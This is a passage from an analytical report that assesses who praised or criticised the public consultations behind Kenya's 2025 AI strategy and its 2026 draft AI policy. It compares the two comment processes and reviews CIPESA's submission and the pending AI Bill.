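Most of the published praise for the consultation comes from people who helped run or fund it. People who only attended a town hall or filled in the survey have published almost nothing about the experience, and the few outside reviewers wrote mainly about the strategy's contents.

### People who worked on the strategy

John Tanui, the principal secretary at Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, wrote in the strategy's acknowledgements that contributors' input had been crucial to reflecting "the diverse needs and perspectives of all Kenyans". The evidence for this is thin, because the survey drew responses from only 17 of the 47 counties and the ministry gave no attendance figures for the town halls.

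Melissa Omino also praised the consultation in broad terms at the launch. BMZ Digital.Global quotes her as saying that the participatory approach gave the strategy "outcomes for all of Kenyan society". She presumably meant intended outcomes, since the strategy had only just been launched. The article introduces her as director of CIPIT but doesn't mention that she was the project's legal expert. That role put her in a good position to see how the drafters used what people told them, which gives her opinion some weight, but she was also assessing her own team's work. The article also quotes Leonida Mutuku, the project's technical governance expert, on training, datasets and inclusive AI, but not on the consultation.

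The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which ran the engagement, says that its town halls and focus groups "surfaced the real needs, built trust, and ensured community priorities shaped the final strategy". It makes this claim in a paper promoting its services to governments. The paper also calls the network an independent broker outside government and donor systems, although German and EU money paid for the Kenyan project.

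Checking part of this claim against the strategy gives mixed results. Focus groups and town halls asked for AI that uses local languages and indigenous knowledge, and the final text lists a maternal health chatbot in local dialects and farming advice in local-language audio among its priority uses. But the ministry says the government had "already identified" these uses, so they may not have come from the consultation. The town halls also asked for a welfare system for displaced workers, but this led to no project. The most convincing evidence the Global Partnership could offer would be a community priority that changed the text, but it doesn't name one.

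CIPIT also published an account describing "extensive consultations" with government, business, academia, civil society, international partners and local communities. The ministry's executive summary has the same phrase and nearly the same list, so CIPIT is probably repeating the ministry's description. CIPIT calls the introduction of its researchers' stakeholder framework "critical" to the strategy's treatment of collaboration. It credits those researchers but doesn't mention Omino's role or that Florence Ogonjo, also of CIPIT, sat in the working group.

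The law firm Bowmans was more open about its involvement. *Kenya* (2025), a client briefing it published four days after the launch, discloses in a footnote that Richard Odongo, a senior associate, represented the firm in the working group. The briefing calls the process consultative and says the group included experts from government, development partners, business, academia and civil society, which is closer to description than praise. Bowmans also has a commercial interest, since it tells clients that the strategy could unlock funding and attract global AI firms to Kenya.

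None of these accounts compares Kenya's consultation with another country's. The German deputy ambassador called it a global example, and BMZ Digital.Global wrote that the participatory process set Kenya's strategy apart, but neither explained what other countries had done. Bowmans lists 11 other African countries with similar strategies but doesn't discuss how any of them consulted the public. The insiders also left out details that outsiders can't find out, such as which proposals met resistance or which comments changed the draft.

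### Participants from outside the drafting team

In its January 2025 message to members, KICTANet described itself as "a key stakeholder" that wanted to provide feedback. It did not object in the message to the very short time for comment, or to the low score for interest that the ministry had given it in its stakeholder map, although it was a likely critic, with a public mailing list and members who had relevant expertise.

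The replies on the list also contain little judgment of the consultation. One member explained how to pick an objective and propose new wording, and made no complaint. Three days earlier another member, Mutheu, had circulated the draft and hoped that the strategy would be robust, flexible and good for innovation. Jacob Ndambuki Ngumi, who runs an organisation for young professionals and helps lead a civil society group on devolution, replied only "Thanks". KICTANet's compiled submission, if it sent one, does not seem to be public.

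The town hall hosts have also said little about how the consultation went. In August 2024, before the county meetings took place, KEPSA, the private sector alliance, said they were meant to gather different perspectives, raise public awareness of AI, and make sure the strategy reflected people's needs, including those of marginalised groups. United Disabled Persons of Kenya, which also convened town halls, does not appear to have published an assessment. The closest thing from a disability perspective is Amnesty Kenya's 2024 column, which commented on the starting point months before the draft appeared.

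ARTICLE 19 and Paradigm Initiative, which campaign on digital rights, don't seem to have published a view of the consultation either. This lack of comment doesn't show that people approved. The ministry's comment form asked for amendments to particular provisions and had no space for complaints about the consultation itself. Any complaints that people did make could be in the submissions, which the ministry hasn't published. People who never heard about the consultation were also unlikely to write about its faults. There is also no evidence of widespread hidden anger, and nobody outside the ministry knows what most participants thought.

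Data workers, who label images and text for training AI systems or moderate the content that the systems handle, are a good example of the problem. Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, gave an interview to the AI Now Institute and two partner organisations before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026. She said that decision-makers have the power to speak for these workers but don't. She didn't mention the strategy or its consultation.

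Kinyua's interview suggests what the ministry might have heard if it had asked data workers directly. When interviewees complained in 2024 about entry-level jobs such as data annotation, the ministry concluded that workers needed better career paths. Kinyua objects to treating the work as entry-level or as a step towards something else, because people have been doing it for years. She wants workers to have fair pay, normal hours, medical cover and the right to know which company they are really working for. A career path might help some of them leave the job, but it wouldn't give those who stay any of these things. The ministry's list of working group members and town hall convenors doesn't include a data workers' organisation.

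### Reviewers with no known part in the work

*A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (Muchiri, 2025), written for the University of Cape Town's law faculty, sorts the strategy's features into "hits" and "misses". Muchiri counted public participation as a hit. In her view, the strategy came out of a consultative process that complied with constitutional values and involved the state, local communities, civil society and international partners.

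This is the clearest independent praise for the consultation, but Muchiri's only evidence is the list of participants. She doesn't discuss the six-day comment period, the missing attendance figures or what the courts have said about reasonable notice. She may have accepted the ministry's description, which would be normal in a short review mostly about something else.

Her main criticism is that the strategy treats local and indigenous communities only as generators of data, validators of systems and passive consumers, when they also create and look after knowledge that AI developers need. A health tool can't work for people whose language it doesn't handle, so she thinks communities have to adapt such tools before they can use them. She calls them "prosumers", meaning both producers and consumers. She also faults the strategy for relying on intellectual property law and leaving out communal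 governance under customary law. As a warning, she cites exclusive rights over a compilation of African languages that restricted further linguistic research.

Some of this criticism is a little harsh, since the strategy does ask for indigenous knowledge and local datasets, and says that communities will help to keep AI solutions relevant. But keeping somebody else's product relevant is quite close to the validating role she describes. The stakeholder map also supports her, because its "communities" group consists of bodies such as KICTANet, the Law Society and the African Union, and includes no local or indigenous community.

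Muchiri's praise and criticism are compatible, since the ministry could have listened to communities and then given them a small part in carrying out the strategy. But her criticism is a reason for more caution about the praise, because communities with much influence on the drafting would probably have secured a larger role.

The Kenya Broadcasting Corporation, the state broadcaster, published a longer critique, *Kenya's AI Strategy*, by Charles, its chief digital media officer and an AI consultant. He called the strategy bold and welcome but said it lacked concrete steps, with budgets, timelines and lines of accountability "still taking shape". He considered three planned data centres modest by international standards and wanted tax breaks, scholarships and a National AI Council with delivery dates. He also proposed a national sandbox for start-ups, apparently overlooking the regulatory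 sandboxes already in the strategy.

Charles's point about execution is well founded, since the governance and ethics projects have no named owners, deadlines or budgets. But he wasn't criticizing the consultation. He counted collaboration with academia and civil society among the strategy's strengths, and his call for public engagement and diverse voices was about the future work of writing African values into rules and school curricula.

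Other outside commentary also focuses on the strategy's content. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*, written for global companies, ranks the strategy among the most structured and forward-looking in sub-Saharan Africa. The International Science Council (2026) said the strategy clearly emphasized collaborative governance, with a proposed AI task force and roles for academia, business and civil society. It also noted that the timeline for this arrangement was still undecided almost a year after the launch.

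Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Muchiri or Charles. In an April 2026 entry for the OECD's policy database, the ministry called the engagement "structured and participatory" and reported that nobody had evaluated the strategy yet but that an evaluation was planned. It didn't specify whether the evaluation would cover the consultation as well as the results.

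### The consultation on the 2026 AI policy

The consultation can be compared with the ministry's next one, which involved many of the same officials and concerned the AI policy that the strategy had called for. Work on the policy began in November 2025 with a workshop at a Nairobi hotel, which the ministry organised with KICTANet and UK International Development. According to TechAfrica News' *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025), participants split into groups on ethics, data governance, innovation and regulation.

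The ministry then set up a technical committee with members from academia, civil society, government, start-ups and international partners. iAfrica reported that KICTANet was the lead implementing partner and that the British High Commission was financing the process. The plan had five phases: scoping, drafting, consultations, finalisation and implementation. The committee scheduled roundtables for February 2026, expected substantial drafts by March, and aimed to finish by June.

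It missed that target because the ministry only opened the draft for public comment in July. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya opens draft AI policy for public consultation* (2026) had reported the announcement by 23 July, and the deadline was 4 August. The table counts both the first day and the deadline.

| | Strategy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation running the engagement | Global Partnership | KICTANet, as lead implementing partner |
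| Main foreign funders | Germany and the EU | United Kingdom |
| Body receiving written comments | Steering committee of seven officials and one GIZ representative | Multi-stakeholder committee |
| Time for written comments | 6 days, 4 of them working days | At least 13 days, 9 of them working days |
| Form of comments | Exact wording of each amendment, with reasons | The same |

The public therefore had at least twice as long to comment on the policy, an improvement particularly for organisations that need to consult their members before responding. The comment period was probably still well short of the 30 days that the law firm Oraro had suggested for significant matters. The template was also no easier for people without legal or policy experience.

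KICTANet's position changed even more. In January 2025 it was asking members for comments with one working day left. By November it was helping to run the process, and its chairman, Ali Hussein, attended the opening workshop. This gave at least one civil society organisation influence over the policy before the ministry had a finished draft. But KICTANet now has a stake in the result, so any praise it gives the 2026 consultation will need the same caution as the Global Partnership's praise for the earlier one. KICTANet also can't represent all of civil society, and the ministry's notice doesn't name the committee's members, so it is hard to tell whether disability groups, trade unions or data workers had seats.

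In its notice, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy said only that submissions would "inform" its review of the policy, as it had in 2025. The Eastleigh Voice reported a stronger promise from the government, that it would incorporate feedback into the final policy. It can't do this for every comment, since some will contradict others. A published list of comments with a short response to each would be more useful than the promise. Tanui also treated some questions as closed, saying the issue was not whether Kenya should embrace AI but how to govern it responsibly.

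### CIPESA's submission and the AI Bill

The most detailed public criticism of the policy came from the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a regional organisation that works on technology and human rights. It sent its recommendations to the committee in August 2026. Kambua explains in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* that CIPESA wanted civil society to have a place on the steering committee, which it described as the top decision-making level. Her summary does not make it entirely clear whether this committee oversees the drafting or would oversee AI policy afterwards. The second seems more likely, because CIPESA also asked for a formal role for civil society in AI governance.

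In either case, the request points to a weakness the strategy process shared, because its steering committee had no civil society member. Officials can outvote one or two outsiders, but a seat would at least let those outsiders see which proposals the committee rejected and object before the decision became final.

CIPESA also asked for accessible language and procedures, and for spending on digital literacy, so that more people could take part in technical debates. It wanted data workers to join high-level policy discussions, a request similar to Kinyua's. The rest of its submission was about the draft's content, and included a call for mandatory human rights assessments for high-risk systems. CIPESA doubted that the proposed AI Council would be independent enough, and recommended giving it power to audit, demand information, enforce the rules and report directly to Parliament. Survey respondents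 had asked for independent oversight two years earlier.

CIPESA published its submission, so readers will be able to compare its proposals with the final policy. A similar comparison does not seem possible for comments on the strategy.

Its other main concern was that Kenya was working on too many overlapping documents. The draft policy commits the government to developing an Act on AI and emerging technologies, which would establish the council and set its powers. According to CIPESA, the draft doesn't mention that a similar Bill is already before the Senate. The two could give different bodies the same job or set different rules for the same AI system. Mary Kerema, the ministry's secretary for ICT, e-government and the digital economy, added to the confusion about how the documents fit together by telling iAfrica that the policy would be the overarching framework from which strategies could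 be developed, although the AI strategy had come first.

Other bodies were also consulting on related rules. Kambua reports in *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya's Draft Guidance Notes on AI and Emerging Technologies* that the data protection commissioner opened two sets of draft guidance for public comment, one on AI and one on emerging technologies. Each consultation may be reasonable by itself, but a small organisation has to read every draft, decide which matters most and answer it on time. Large companies and law firms can do this much more easily, so separate consultations may favour them even when all are open to everyone.

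Kambua called the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 controversial and reported significant concerns about over-regulation and censorship. *Kenya's AI Bill must put workers at the centre*, an opinion article in The Standard, argues that the Bill protects too few people. It says the Bill relies on a traditional idea of employment that could exclude gig workers and digital labourers, and that it imposes no duty to consult workers or bargain with them.

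The Bill also disrupted the strategy's plan to adopt a policy before an Act. In August 2026 the Bill was before the Senate while the ministry was still finalising the policy.
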